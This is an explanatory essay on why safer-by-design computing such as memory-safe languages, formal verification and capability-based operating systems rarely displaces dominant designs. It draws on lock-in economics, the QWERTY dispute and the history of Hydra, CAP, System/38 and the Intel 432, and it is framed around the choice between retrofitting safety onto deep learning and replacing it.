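# Why Safer-by-Design Computing Rarely Displaces the Dominant Design, and What That Implies for AI Safety

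## What is a safer-by-design system, and what counts as displacing another?

A computing system is safer by design when its makers built it so that a stated class of failure cannot occur, or can occur only in a small marked part of it. Examples include operating systems built on capabilities (unforgeable tokens that name a resource and grant the right to use it), memory-safe programming languages, programs with machine-checked proofs, and architectures made for safety-critical machines. Several of these ideas are nearly as old as computing. Yet the operating systems and browsers that most people depend on are written largely in C and C++, which lack such guarantees, and the makers of these systems add protection afterwards. A retrofit is a safety measure added to a design that was not built around it.

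Artificial intelligence researchers face the same choice. They disagree about whether to add safety to deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, or replace it with a design whose safety is easier to guarantee. Deep learning is the incumbent, meaning the design that most users, suppliers and tools already depend on. Computing has faced versions of this choice for decades, and a very small bug can illustrate the options.

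### One write past the end of an array

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells. People who program in C seldom handle the numbers themselves. The compiler, a program that translates source text into instructions for the processor, settles where each variable goes. Take three lines of C:

```
int ids[3];
int is_admin = 0;
ids[3] = 456;
```

The array `ids` has room for three whole numbers. C counts from zero, so the valid positions are 0, 1 and 2, but the last line writes to position 3. The first example in MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, is a mistake of this form. A C compiler may translate the line anyway. The processor then moves three places along from the array's starting address and stores 456 there.

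Suppose the compiler has put `is_admin` in that place. The variable held 0, meaning the current user had no administrator rights. It now holds 456. The program doesn't crash, and the next check of the user's rights succeeds because C treats any nonzero number as true.

Memory safety guarantees that a program touches only memory it is entitled to use, and only while that memory is valid. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) reports that memory-safety errors have accounted for about two thirds of critical security vulnerabilities for more than twenty years, in every major body of systems software, including Windows, Linux, Android and iOS.

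### Five responses

Testing can find some of these bugs, but it can miss those that appear only on inputs nobody tried. GNU's *Buffer Overruns* recommends Valgrind, which catches many overruns as a program runs, and the GCC compiler's "sanitizer" options, which add checks to the program for the same purpose. A suitable sanitizer would catch the bug in the three lines above immediately, because the bad write happens on every run. But another of MITRE's examples copies a host name into a space of 64 bytes. Ordinary names fit, so the overrun appears only when an attacker supplies a very long one. Watson and colleagues observe that the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities has stayed roughly constant for two decades despite heavy investment in code review and automated bug-finding. This is somewhat weaker evidence against testing than it seems, because the amount of code presumably grew in that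 time.

Hardening makes the bugs that remain in shipped software harder to exploit. A compiler can place a known value, called a canary, beside data that determine which code runs next, and add a check that halts the program if the value has changed. An operating system can shuffle the positions of code and data in memory so that attackers cannot predict their addresses. A processor can refuse to execute instructions from memory meant only for data. These measures have spread widely because they require little or no change to source code.

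None of these measures stops the overrun in the example. The write never reaches the canary, the shuffling moves `is_admin` and the array together, and the attacker doesn't run any injected code. MITRE warns that overruns can still change nearby variables when data memory is non-executable. Hardening also becomes less effective over time, as Watson and colleagues explain, because each measure covers a narrow range of attacks or depends on secrets that attackers can guess or obtain.

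Confinement leaves the bug in place and limits the damage. It depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware on behalf of every program. A program can open a file only through a system call, a request that passes control to the operating system. Reiher's *Access Control* describes how the system can then check the request before allowing it. Checking every use of memory this way would be much too slow. Instead, the operating system and the hardware give each running program its own virtual memory, so one program's addresses do not lead to another program's data.

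Engineers can go further and put risky code in a sandbox, a separate process with very few rights. In the example, `is_admin` still changes, but the attacker gains only the rights the program already had and can't reach the rest of the machine. Google's *Rust in Android platform* (2021) notes that each extra process takes memory and time, and that attackers can chain several bugs together in code with many bugs.

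A memory-safe language prevents the out-of-bounds write itself. In Rust, a language for systems software, the compiler rejects the index 3 on an array of three elements. If the index is known only at run time, the program checks it against the array's length and, if it is out of bounds, stops before writing, so `is_admin` stays 0. Stopping may still be a failure, for instance in a server that people need. The checks don't catch an ordinary assignment that wrongly sets `is_admin` to 1. Rust also allows sections marked "unsafe", in which the programmer, rather than the compiler, must ensure that some operations are safe. Watson and colleagues consider some of these sections unavoidable in practice. Java, JavaScript and Python programs often run on software written in C or C++, which are not memory-safe.

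Formal verification aims to show that the failure never happens. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, and then constructs a mathematical proof that the program meets it on every possible run. A computer checks the proof. In the example, a minimal specification would require every index into `ids` to be from 0 to 2. The proof would fail at the last line, exposing the error. Researchers have verified much larger programs this way, including seL4, an operating-system kernel.

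A proof covers only what the specification states. If the specification does not cover who may become an administrator, a fully verified program can give everyone administrator rights. Watson and colleagues also say that formal methods offer very high assurance but have very substantial development costs, and that the need for proofs can constrain the design.

Testing and hardening are retrofits, since both work on a program that can still contain the overrun. The safe language and the proof are safety by design, at least for the code they cover. Confinement is a retrofit against the overrun, but it is safety by design against one program overwriting another's memory, because the system gives the program no address with which to do it. Calling a system safer by design therefore means little without specifying the class of failure.

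New hardware makes the line between a retrofit and a new design even less clear. CHERI, a processor technology, attaches limits to each pointer (a stored memory address) and can stop the bad write in existing C code with few or no changes to the source. It retrofits the C program by redesigning the processor that runs it.

Each of these guarantees also depends on a trusted computing base, the set of parts that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For a sandbox, this base includes the kernel and the processor. A Rust program adds the compiler and the unsafe sections, and a verified program adds the proof checker. Engineers do better to shrink this base than to strengthen a large one. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, an essay by a security practitioner, traces this observation back several decades. One wrong line in a kernel of several million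 can be enough to give an attacker the whole machine, and safety by design helps largely by moving that risk into parts small enough to inspect.

### Behaviour that comes from training

In the array example, the fault is in a line that a person wrote and another person can point to. Most of what a neural network does can't be traced to such a line. The network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers, many billions of them in a large language model. Developers start with more or less random values. They feed in an example, such as a passage of text with the next word withheld, and compare the network's output with the right answer. A procedure then works out which small change to each number would reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly.

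After a great many repetitions, the network predicts well. Further training favours the answers that human or automatic graders prefer. The network's response to a new input depends on all of its learned numbers together, and nobody has written a rule for it.

Developers can test and confine a network much as they would a C program. They can also write the software that runs it in a memory-safe language, which prevents out-of-bounds array access but doesn't guarantee that the network's answers are honest or safe. Proving that the network behaves well would require a specification of good behavior, and "never help anyone build a weapon" is much harder to state precisely than "every index lies between 0 and 2".

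### Four outcomes, and the trouble with "dominant"

When a safer design meets an incumbent, the contest can end in four ways:

- Displacement: the safer design becomes the default for new work in the incumbent's main market.
- Absorption: the incumbent takes over part of the safer design and stays dominant.
- Niche survival: the safer design lasts only where failure is unusually costly or a rule requires it.
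- Disappearance: the safer design drops out of use altogether.

People argue most about absorption because both sides can call it a win. According to lecture slides from Stanford, capabilities never fully took off as the interface between programs and the kernel, but programmers readily use them under other names, such as the "file descriptors" through which Unix programs handle open files, and the FreeBSD operating system now ships with a capability mode. This counts as absorption because Unix-like systems kept their market and adopted part of the rival idea.

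The management paper *Old technology responses to new technology threats* (Adner and Snow, 2010) uses "racing" for improving an old technology to fight off a new one, and "retreat" for moving the old one to a different part of the market. In computing, the safer newcomer has ended up in a small market more often than the old technology has.

Anderson and Tushman proposed in 1990 that, to be dominant, a single configuration or a narrow range of them must take more than 50% of new sales or installations and hold that share for at least four years. Murmann and Frenken (2006), who quote this test in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, show how much its result depends on the level of detail, the boundary of the market and the time scale. In cars, for example, the internal combustion engine became dominant in 1902, while at a finer level of detail, the V-8 version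 became dominant in the 1930s.

Android, Google's operating system for phones, shows the same thing in software. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that about 21% of new native code (C, C++ and Rust) in that release was in Rust, so the unsafe languages were still well ahead. If Java and Kotlin are included, Android 13 was the first release in which most new code was in a memory-safe language, as Watson and colleagues report. The Android Open Source Project's undated page *Memory unsafety* states that over 70% of the whole platform's code is memory-unsafe. The choice of machine matters just as much, since a design could be standard in aircraft, rare on servers and absent from phones.

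The definition above measures displacement by new work because almost nothing would qualify if all existing code had to change. Old code is rarely converted. Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost about a trillion dollars. Rewriting is only part of the switching cost, which also includes moving skills, tools and suppliers.

The Android record also suggests that much of the benefit comes from new code. Over six years, Google moved new development to safe languages and left most old code alone, and memory-safety errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's reported vulnerabilities. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports a share below 20% for the first time. A share can fall because other kinds of bug have increased, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

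### Counting the successes

People who ask why safer designs lose tend to start with famous losers, which can predetermine their answer. In *Computer Systems Research*, a scorecard of ideas from the field, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1999) listed capabilities, formal methods and security itself among the ideas that had not worked, under the heading "NO (Not Yet?)". A historian who read only that column would conclude that the market rejects safety.

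Lampson's "yes" column, however, includes virtual memory and address spaces, which stop one program from overwriting another. They also serve other purposes, which no doubt helped their adoption, but they do rule out a class of failure. They were adopted so widely that few people now think of them as a safety measure. Garbage collection, the automatic recovery of unused memory on which Java and many other safe languages rely, was a "maybe" in 1999, but the programmer Dan Luu called it "a huge Yes" when he rescored the list in 2015.

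Such a distortion can be large. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) examined the belief that the first firm to sell a new kind of product keeps a large share of the market. Earlier studies, which drew on databases of surviving firms, had put that share at around 30%. Golder and Tellis used historical records for 36 product categories and included the pioneers that had failed. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that the average share was 10%. Among survivors the average was 19%, so the missing failures explain about half of the gap between 30% and 10%, and differences in definition and measurement may explain the rest. Omitting failures made pioneers look more successful than they were, whereas a list of celebrated failures makes safer designs look less successful than they were.

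The remedy is to choose the contenders before looking at the results, as *Innovation ecosystems and the pace of substitution* does for ten generations of the equipment that prints circuits onto chips. Some became dominant within a year, some took ten years, and some never became dominant. Studying only the last group would have made substitution look impossible.

The count also depends on its date. Of the twelve ideas in Luu's table that Lampson did not mark "yes" in 1999, Luu's corrected verdicts for 2015 are higher for eight and lower for one. Capabilities went from "no" to "yes". Luu first left them at "no", then changed the verdict because of their use on phones.

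## How can a less safe design keep its lead?

Even by Luu's more favorable assessments, several safer ideas took decades to catch on. Economists have an explanation that doesn't assume buyers choose badly. Many technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more useful to each user as more people use them. An operating system with many users attracts programs, trained staff and bug fixes, which attract more users. A new system can therefore be better designed and still be the worse choice for each person considering it.

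### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this idea into a small mathematical model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Half the buyers, called R, have a natural preference for A. The other half, called S, prefer B. For an S buyer, the two technologies are worth:

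```
A:  aS + s × (number of A users)
B:  bS + s × (number of B users)
```

`aS` and `bS` are the values of the two technologies to an S buyer when they have no other users, and `s` is the value each existing user adds. R buyers use the same formulas with their own numbers.

At first all buyers follow their own taste, so A's lead rises and falls at random. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows that S buyers, who prefer B, choose A once its lead exceeds (bS − aS)/s. Suppose S buyers rate B higher by 2, and each user of a design adds 0.1 to its value. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, S buyers choose A too. Every later buyer then widens A's lead, so B never gets another customer. Economists call this lock-in. If R buyers favour A just as strongly, B can win the same way.

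One technology is certain to take the market eventually, but which one depends on the order in which users arrive. With these numbers, a head start of ten users gives A about a three-in-four chance of taking the market.

In an earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur points out that a small government subsidy for the losing technology achieves nothing after lock-in, while a large one can drive out the winner. He adds that both technologies can survive if the gains from extra users level off, which may be how some safer designs keep a niche.

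Arthur suggests that petrol cars may have won this way. They gained their edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. He cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam car could match an ordinary car in weight and fuel cost. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light-water reactors dominate nuclear power largely because of an early start and heavy development, even though experts consider them inferior to other types. Both arguments depend on engineers' estimates of machines that never got the same development as the winning designs.

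### Three ways for a newcomer to win

Arthur's buyers are replacing worn-out equipment, so his model leaves out the cost of switching from a technology that still works. It also doesn't let B's users benefit from what A's users have built. An invented example can show the effect of adding both this cost and this benefit. Incumbent A is worth 8, plus 0.1 for each of its 100 users. Safer B is worth 10 and has no users.

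| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B starts from nothing | 18 | 10 | A |
| B can use 90% of A's ecosystem | 18 | 10 + 9 = 19 | B |
| The same, with a switching cost of 2 | 18 | 19 − 2 = 17 | A |

B wins when its intrinsic advantage exceeds the switching cost plus the value of the part of A's ecosystem it can't use. In the second row, an advantage of 2 exceeds a loss of 1. In the third, the loss and the switching cost add up to 3, so B would need an advantage of more than 3. B's makers can therefore improve B itself, make it more compatible with A's ecosystem, or reduce the switching cost.

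How much compatibility helps B depends on the switching cost and on how many users A has. A switching cost of 2 cancels B's whole advantage, so even perfect compatibility would only produce a tie. Compatibility of 90% also helps less as A grows, because the missing 10% puts B at a disadvantage of 1 when A has 100 users and 2 when A has 200. Above 200 users, B loses even with no switching cost, so a late challenger needs to be more compatible than an early one.

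Someone starting a new project with no old code or habits has no switching cost, so they compare B at 19 with A at 18 and choose B. For existing users, the switching cost lowers B to 17, so they stay with A. A safer design can therefore win new projects long before it replaces existing systems.

### The keyboard dispute

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from clashing. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival inventors soon found ways to eliminate the clashes, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

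David's explanation starts with touch typing, which developed around the QWERTY keyboard. A machine was of little use without a typist who knew its layout. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists had reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. Similarly, programmers' habits and existing code are hard to change, so new software tools tend to be designed around them.

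David needed separate evidence that QWERTY was a bad keyboard. He relied on a rival layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s, and on US Navy experiments in which the gains from Dvorak's layout covered the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and retold their findings in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason. They tracked down a copy of the Navy report. In the Navy's study, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak and went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours. Eighteen others retrained on QWERTY and improved by 28%.

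But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak was also the Navy's leading expert on such studies and, according to Earle Strong, a later investigator, ran the experiment himself.

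Strong ran his own test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists practised on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY.

Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, sides with David and Arthur. He points to three studies in which Dvorak was faster by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and argues that even an advantage this small should have let Dvorak win if nothing stood in its way. That is a fair point about beginners, who have no old habits to lose. But these gains are far smaller than the 20–40% in the Apple advertisement that David quoted. QWERTY may be an example of lock-in, but probably not to a much worse layout.

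In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis extend the criticism to the whole theory. They accept that history can settle a choice between equally good options, or leave people with a choice that looks poor only in hindsight. In their view, markets fail only when people could have known that another option was better and had a practical way to get it. They say nobody has convincingly documented such a case.

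They expect such cases to be rare because the owner of a better technology can profit by paying people to move. In the invented example above, suppose switching is free and B can't use any of A's ecosystem. The first user to leave A loses 8, but each departure makes A a little worse and B a little better. Payments totaling about 164 would bring over the first 40 users, and the rest would follow unpaid. All 100 users would then get 20 instead of 18, a total gain of 200. An owner who could collect most of that gain through prices would profit. If switching costs 2 per person, the gain disappears and users have no reason to move.

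Video recorders are their main historical example. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975, and the rival VHS format reached American shops in 1977 with a longer playing time. VHS was outselling Betamax there within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

Laboratory experiments have found much the same. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, reports that Hossain and Morgan looked in 2009 for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. Railway history suggests something in between. According to a review of Douglas Puffert's work on track gauges, quoted in Klein's *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (2010), the people involved understood these feedbacks and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred, but did not have perfect foresight.

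These objections are weaker for safety. The owner of a better design can profit only if there is something to own, and nobody can charge for the general idea of memory safety or capabilities. A company that controls a whole platform, as Google does with Android, is better placed to collect the gains. The video case was also decided by playing time, which buyers could compare in the shop more easily than they can compare safety.

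### Buyers who cannot see safety

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons" explains what happens when buyers can't judge quality. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) applies the idea to computer security. Its example has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who might get either kind will pay about $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars refuse to sell, so only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000.

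Much the same can happen to software. A company that spends two more years making its product secure can't easily prove the added security to customers, so it can't charge for it. In the worked example, B's advantage of 2 affects users' choice only if they notice it. If they see none of it, B is worth 17 to them at 90% compatibility and loses even when switching is free.

Buyers also have little reason to care about losses that fall on someone else. Anderson compares fraud at cash machines in several countries. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks, which had more to lose, had much less fraud and spent less on security, though other differences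 between the countries may also have contributed.

Anderson adds a reason software companies may actively avoid safety. In a market with increasing returns, the winner is often the company that first attracts other firms to write programs for its system. Strict security makes those programs harder to write, so a company can rationally follow the philosophy he sums up as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

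Making a product secure after its release is harder than it sounds. Anderson imagined a large product with a million bugs. A part-time attacker finds one bug in a year, while the defenders find 100,000, yet there is only a 10% chance that the defenders have found the attacker's bug. He saw two remedies: a single fix that removes many bugs at once, such as a new compiler, or a security-critical core so small that people can find all its bugs. Both are close to safety by design. He doubted that such a core would arrive soon because it would make applications harder to develop.

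If Anderson is right, a better or more compatible design may not be enough to win adoption. Adoption should rise when the law makes suppliers or operators pay for failures, or when a trustworthy test shows buyers how safe a design is, even if the design stays the same.

### "Worse is better"

Richard Gabriel, who had backed a losing design, reached a similar conclusion. He had founded Lucid, which sold tools for Lisp, a programming language with automatic memory management. By 1989 the Lisp business was going badly while the Unix operating system and the C language spread. When a colleague asked why people preferred Unix and C, he joked that "worse is better", then tried to work out why that might be true.

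In *The Rise of Worse is Better*, Gabriel contrasts two styles of design. In the style he associates with MIT, a system must be correct and consistent, even if that requires a complicated implementation. Designers who follow the other style put simplicity first, especially in the implementation, and will give up some correctness to get it.

His example is an interruption in the middle of a long system call. An MIT-style system would back out of the call cleanly and resume it later, which takes difficult code. Early Unix could return an error and leave each program to try again. This made the system simpler, but every programmer had to remember to check for the error. C similarly leaves array bounds checks to the programmer.

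A simple system needs few resources and moves easily to new machines, so it spreads while the designers of a more complete system are still working. Its many users then improve it until it is nearly good enough. If this is right, safer designs will do best when they arrive early, in small pieces, on ordinary machines. The incumbent should also absorb its rivals' features, because its users keep adding whatever they miss most.

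Gabriel was never sure of his argument. Under the pseudonym Nickieben Bourbaki, he attacked it in *Worse is Better is Worse*, then published a rebuttal under his real name. For a conference panel in 2000, he wrote one paper against the idea and another, *Back to the Future*, in favour of it. "I still can't decide," he writes in his history of the idea on his website, Dreamsongs.

His caution seems right, since the essay generalises from very few contests. Lisp also had problems largely unrelated to design philosophy. Many of its customers were AI companies, which were struggling at the time, and some of them blamed Lisp for their own failures.

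### The hardware lottery

A design can move easily to new machines only if those machines suit it. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often win because they fit the available hardware and software, rather than because they are better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had the central ideas by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the huge number of multiplications involved. Graphics chips, which companies had developed largely for video games, could do many multiplications at once. Neural networks took off after researchers began running them on these chips.

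Existing hardware can reinforce a design's lead. Chips take years and a great deal of money to develop, so manufacturers build them for programs that already have customers. An idea that needs a different chip runs slowly on existing ones, so it attracts few users, and manufacturers have little reason to build the chip it needs. Intel tried anyway in the early 1980s with the 432, a processor built around capabilities, and it failed. Today's AI chips and software could hold back alternatives to deep learning in the same way.

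On this account, a safer design that runs well on existing chips should spread faster than an equally safe one that needs new hardware. Hooker's argument can't show that any particular neglected idea would have succeeded on better hardware, because some ideas run slowly for a different reason: they require more computation on any machine.

### Perhaps the safer designs were worse products

Many safer designs may not have been better overall, although all these explanations could apply to one that was. A system can rule out a class of failure and still be slow, hard to learn or short of features, and preventing those failures may burden its users more than the failures would. The Dvorak keyboard is a warning against assuming that the losing design was better, because for more than forty years people repeated a claim of superiority that rested largely on the inventor's own tests.

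Lock-in and poor quality are hard to separate because use improves a product. Arthur argues, with steam cars as an example, that the technology people adopt gets the engineers, the money and the experience. A safer design may therefore have been worse when it lost because so few people had used it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that nobody can test a claim about how good an abandoned technology would have become. Both points seem correct, so a benchmark showing that a design was slow when it lost can't settle why it lost.

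Better evidence would come from the time of the choice, and from people with no stake in the result. Strong's typing test is a good model because it compared the new keyboard with the best use of the old one. A similar test for software would compare a rewrite in a safer language with improvements to the existing program that cost the same. Surveys of how programmers choose languages also help, although people don't always know why they chose something.

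Changing one factor at a time would be more revealing. If adoption jumps when engineers make a safer design compatible with old code, without making it faster or safer, incompatibility had been holding it back. If adoption rises only after the design becomes faster, the product itself was probably the problem. If it rises after a change in liability, buyers had been ignoring a cost that fell on others.

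New kinds of machine offer another test of lock-in because they start with no users. If lock-in is holding safer designs back, they should do better there than on desktop computers or servers. Repeated failures in these new markets would suggest that the safer designs were worse products. The test is imperfect because companies bring their old code and programmers with them.

What people do after switching also matters. Staying with the safer design proves little, since leaving would mean a second switching cost. But if people go back despite that cost, the safer design was probably the worse product for them.

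## Why did capability-based operating systems not replace Unix and Windows?

Capability-based operating systems offer an unusually thorough test of these explanations. Universities and companies have built them since the 1960s, some on ordinary machines and some on processors designed for capabilities. Most disappeared, but one sold to businesses for decades. Another failed so badly that engineers still argue about the cause.

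### Lists and tokens

Unix and Windows attach an access-control list to each file, naming users and what each may do with it. When a program tries to open `report.txt`, the kernel checks which user the program is running for, looks for that user on the file's list, and allows or refuses the request.

When a program makes a request, the kernel applies all of the user's rights, without the program specifying which to use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this ambient authority in *Capability Myths Demolished*. In *Secure Applications Need Flexible Operating Systems*, Mazières and Kaashoek give the example of gzip, a file compressor. It needs to read one file and write another, but on Unix it can access everything its user can. An attacker who takes over gzip with a malformed file gains the same access.

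In a capability system, the kernel typically keeps a table for each running program. Each entry identifies an object, such as a file, and the operations the program may perform on it. The program refers to entries by number, as in "write this record to entry 4". Another program cannot use that number to reach the same object, because its own entry 4 refers to something else, and no program can edit its table directly. If gzip starts with one entry for its input and one for its output, it cannot even request a third file.

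Programs pass capabilities to each other in messages. To have a document printed, for example, an editor needs a capability for the printing service, which lets it send the service a message, and a capability for the document, which it encloses in the message. The kernel then adds the document capability to the service's table. Without a capability for the service, the editor could not pass it anything. This makes it possible to confine a group of untrusted programs. If no chain of capabilities leads out of the group, its members cannot pass their access to any program outside it.

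With an access list, the owner can easily take access back by deleting a name. A capability, however, stays in the service's table. The editor can prepare for this by creating a forwarder, a small object that relays requests to the document, and giving the service a capability for the forwarder alone. To end the access, the editor switches the forwarder off. The service's capability, and any copies it passed on, can then no longer be used to reach the document. Miller and colleagues trace this method to a 1974 thesis by David Redell.

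### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy calls the story "nearly true" and says that only inessential details have been changed.

Tymshare's Fortran compiler collected statistics on how people used the language and wrote them to a file called STAT in a system directory called SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records in a file called BILL.

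The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user typed the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler is the confused deputy. It had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, but some users might have good reason to send output there. Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. By then the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

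With capabilities, the compiler starts with a token for STAT, and a user who wants debugging output supplies a token for the file that should receive it. This user has no token for BILL, and typing its name has no effect because the compiler doesn't open output files by name. Each token both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it, so one party can no longer choose the file while another provides the permission.

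A careless programmer could still send debugging output through the token for STAT. Miller and colleagues accept that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs. They claim only that, in a capability system, an attacker can't trick a program into using its own rights on a file the attacker merely names. Unix had bugs of this type. Mazières and Kaashoek describe one in `at`, a NetBSD command for scheduling jobs. The command ran with full administrator rights and could take its input from a file the user named, so until programmers fixed it, any user could read any file on the machine.

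### From Hydra to EROS

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the idea of capabilities in the mid-1960s, in a design for an operating system that existed only on paper. Early capability-based systems were slow. The CAL project at Berkeley switched between protection domains, the sets of capabilities that pieces of code run with, entirely in software. *In Support of Domain Structure for Operating Systems* (Cook, 1979) gives the overhead of these switches as one reason the project ended early.

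Hydra, built at Carnegie-Mellon University in the 1970s, had the same trouble. It ran on a machine assembled from PDP-11 minicomputers, which had no hardware support for capabilities. Henry Levy reports in *The Hydra System*, a chapter of his 1984 survey of capability machines, that switching domains took over 35 milliseconds, so a program that did nothing else could switch fewer than thirty times a second. Programmers therefore used a few large domains instead of many small ones, which gave up much of the protection. Hydra never became popular with the university's own programmers, and its hardware was retired in March 1980.

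The University of Cambridge did much better with a computer called CAP, which switched domains in microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. Cook measured 0.24 milliseconds for a switch and return. That was still twenty times as long as an ordinary procedure call, so he counted the extra switches that real programs caused. Compiling a program made 11,786 requests to the operating system, which caused 2,810 extra switches. Rebuilding the operating system made only 1,733 requests but caused 6,135 extra switches. At 0.24 milliseconds each, the extra switches add up to about 0.7 seconds in the first case and 1.5 seconds in the second.

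Cook concluded that small domains had acceptable overhead with the right hardware, but cautioned that he had tested only one system. CAP provided a useful computing service at Cambridge but did not become a commercial product line.

In IBM's System/38, which reached customers in 1980, each 32-bit word of memory had a hidden extra bit called a tag, as Levy explains in *The IBM System/38*. A capability filled four words, and the machine accepted it only if all four tags were set. If a program wrote ordinary data over any of those words, the machine cleared that word's tag and the capability stopped working.

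Customers didn't need to know any of this. They wrote business programs in COBOL and RPG, and the compilers produced an intermediate language that the system translated for the underlying hardware. The design was also a compromise, because each user had a profile listing the objects they could use, much as an access list would. IBM carried the approach over to the AS/400, and it survives in a large niche, among companies that still run the AS/400's descendant, IBM i.

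Hardy's group built KeyKOS, in which everything depended on capabilities, but it never reached a mass market. Hardy writes that capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms that the resulting systems were usually smaller than ones built on access lists. He also calls their performance excellent, but he gives no figures, and he was the senior architect at the company that made KeyKOS.

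Jonathan Shapiro and colleagues continued this line of work with EROS, which they presented in 1999 as "a fast capability system". Shapiro and Samuel Weber also verified its mechanism for confining programs. EROS remained a research system, but the verified kernel seL4 still uses capabilities to control access.

### How much of the Intel 432's slowness came from capabilities?

Intel's iAPX 432 damaged the idea of capability-based systems more than any other failure. Intel began the project in 1975, hoping to build something like Hydra in hardware, and spent more than 100 person-years on the design and layout of the chips. In *The Intel iAPX 432*, Levy describes a machine in which everything, including running programs and the processors themselves, was an object reached through a capability. Reading one byte could take four memory references: one for the capability, two for tables that located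 the object, and one for the byte. Small on-chip caches were meant to avoid most of the table lookups.

The 432 arrived in 1981, years late. According to *The complex history of Intel i960 RISC* (2023), it was much slower than competing processors and even slower than the 8086, which Intel had designed as a stopgap. By 1983, customers and universities had little more than 100 systems.

Many people blamed the capabilities. Robert Colwell and his colleagues at Carnegie-Mellon checked, using an Intel simulator that showed what the processor did in every cycle. Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues (1985), in *Instruction Sets and Beyond*, start from published tests in which the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as a VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer. They found several causes:

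- The compiler did almost no optimisation. It repeated costly calculations and kept changing the set of objects the program could address when there was no need.
- The chip had no data cache and no registers for a program's local data, so it went to memory constantly. It spent 25 to 40% of its time waiting.
- Every procedure call created a new protected environment, even when the two procedures trusted each other. Allowing unprotected calls where they were appropriate would have made one benchmark, Dhrystone, run 20% faster.

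Smotherman's *Intel 432 (1975-1985)* summarises Colwell's later figures for more of these causes. The compiler reduced the machine's throughput by 25 to 35%, and weaknesses in the instruction set reduced it by another 5 to 10%. With these problems fixed, and with registers and wider data paths added, the 432's way of handling objects would still have slowed it by a factor of two to three.

By a rough calculation, these figures account for a slowdown of about five times, well short of ten to twenty. Losing 35% of throughput and then 10% of what remains leaves about 58%, a slowdown of 1.7 times, and the objects multiply that by three. The missing registers, narrow data paths and slow memory must account for much of the rest, along with the unequal comparison between a set of microchips and a minicomputer that filled a cabinet.

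Colwell concluded that the 432 was slow because it "got some basic things wrong", not because of its philosophy. His figures support only part of that conclusion. Capabilities were probably not the largest cause, but a chip that ran at a third to half of its possible speed would have struggled to find buyers even with a perfect compiler. It was probably the 432's particular use of capabilities that slowed the chip, since capabilities don't require a new protected environment for every call.

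Cantrill (2008), in *Revisiting the Intel 432*, thinks Colwell put too little blame on the object and capability concepts. The object system took up space on the chip, and presumably much of the designers' attention and budget, which left less for ordinary features. Besides lacking a cache and registers, the chip did not allow instructions to contain any constant other than 0 or 1. If Cantrill is right, some of the performance losses that Colwell counted separately were indirect effects of the capabilities. The claim is hard to check because we don't know what chip Intel would have built without them.

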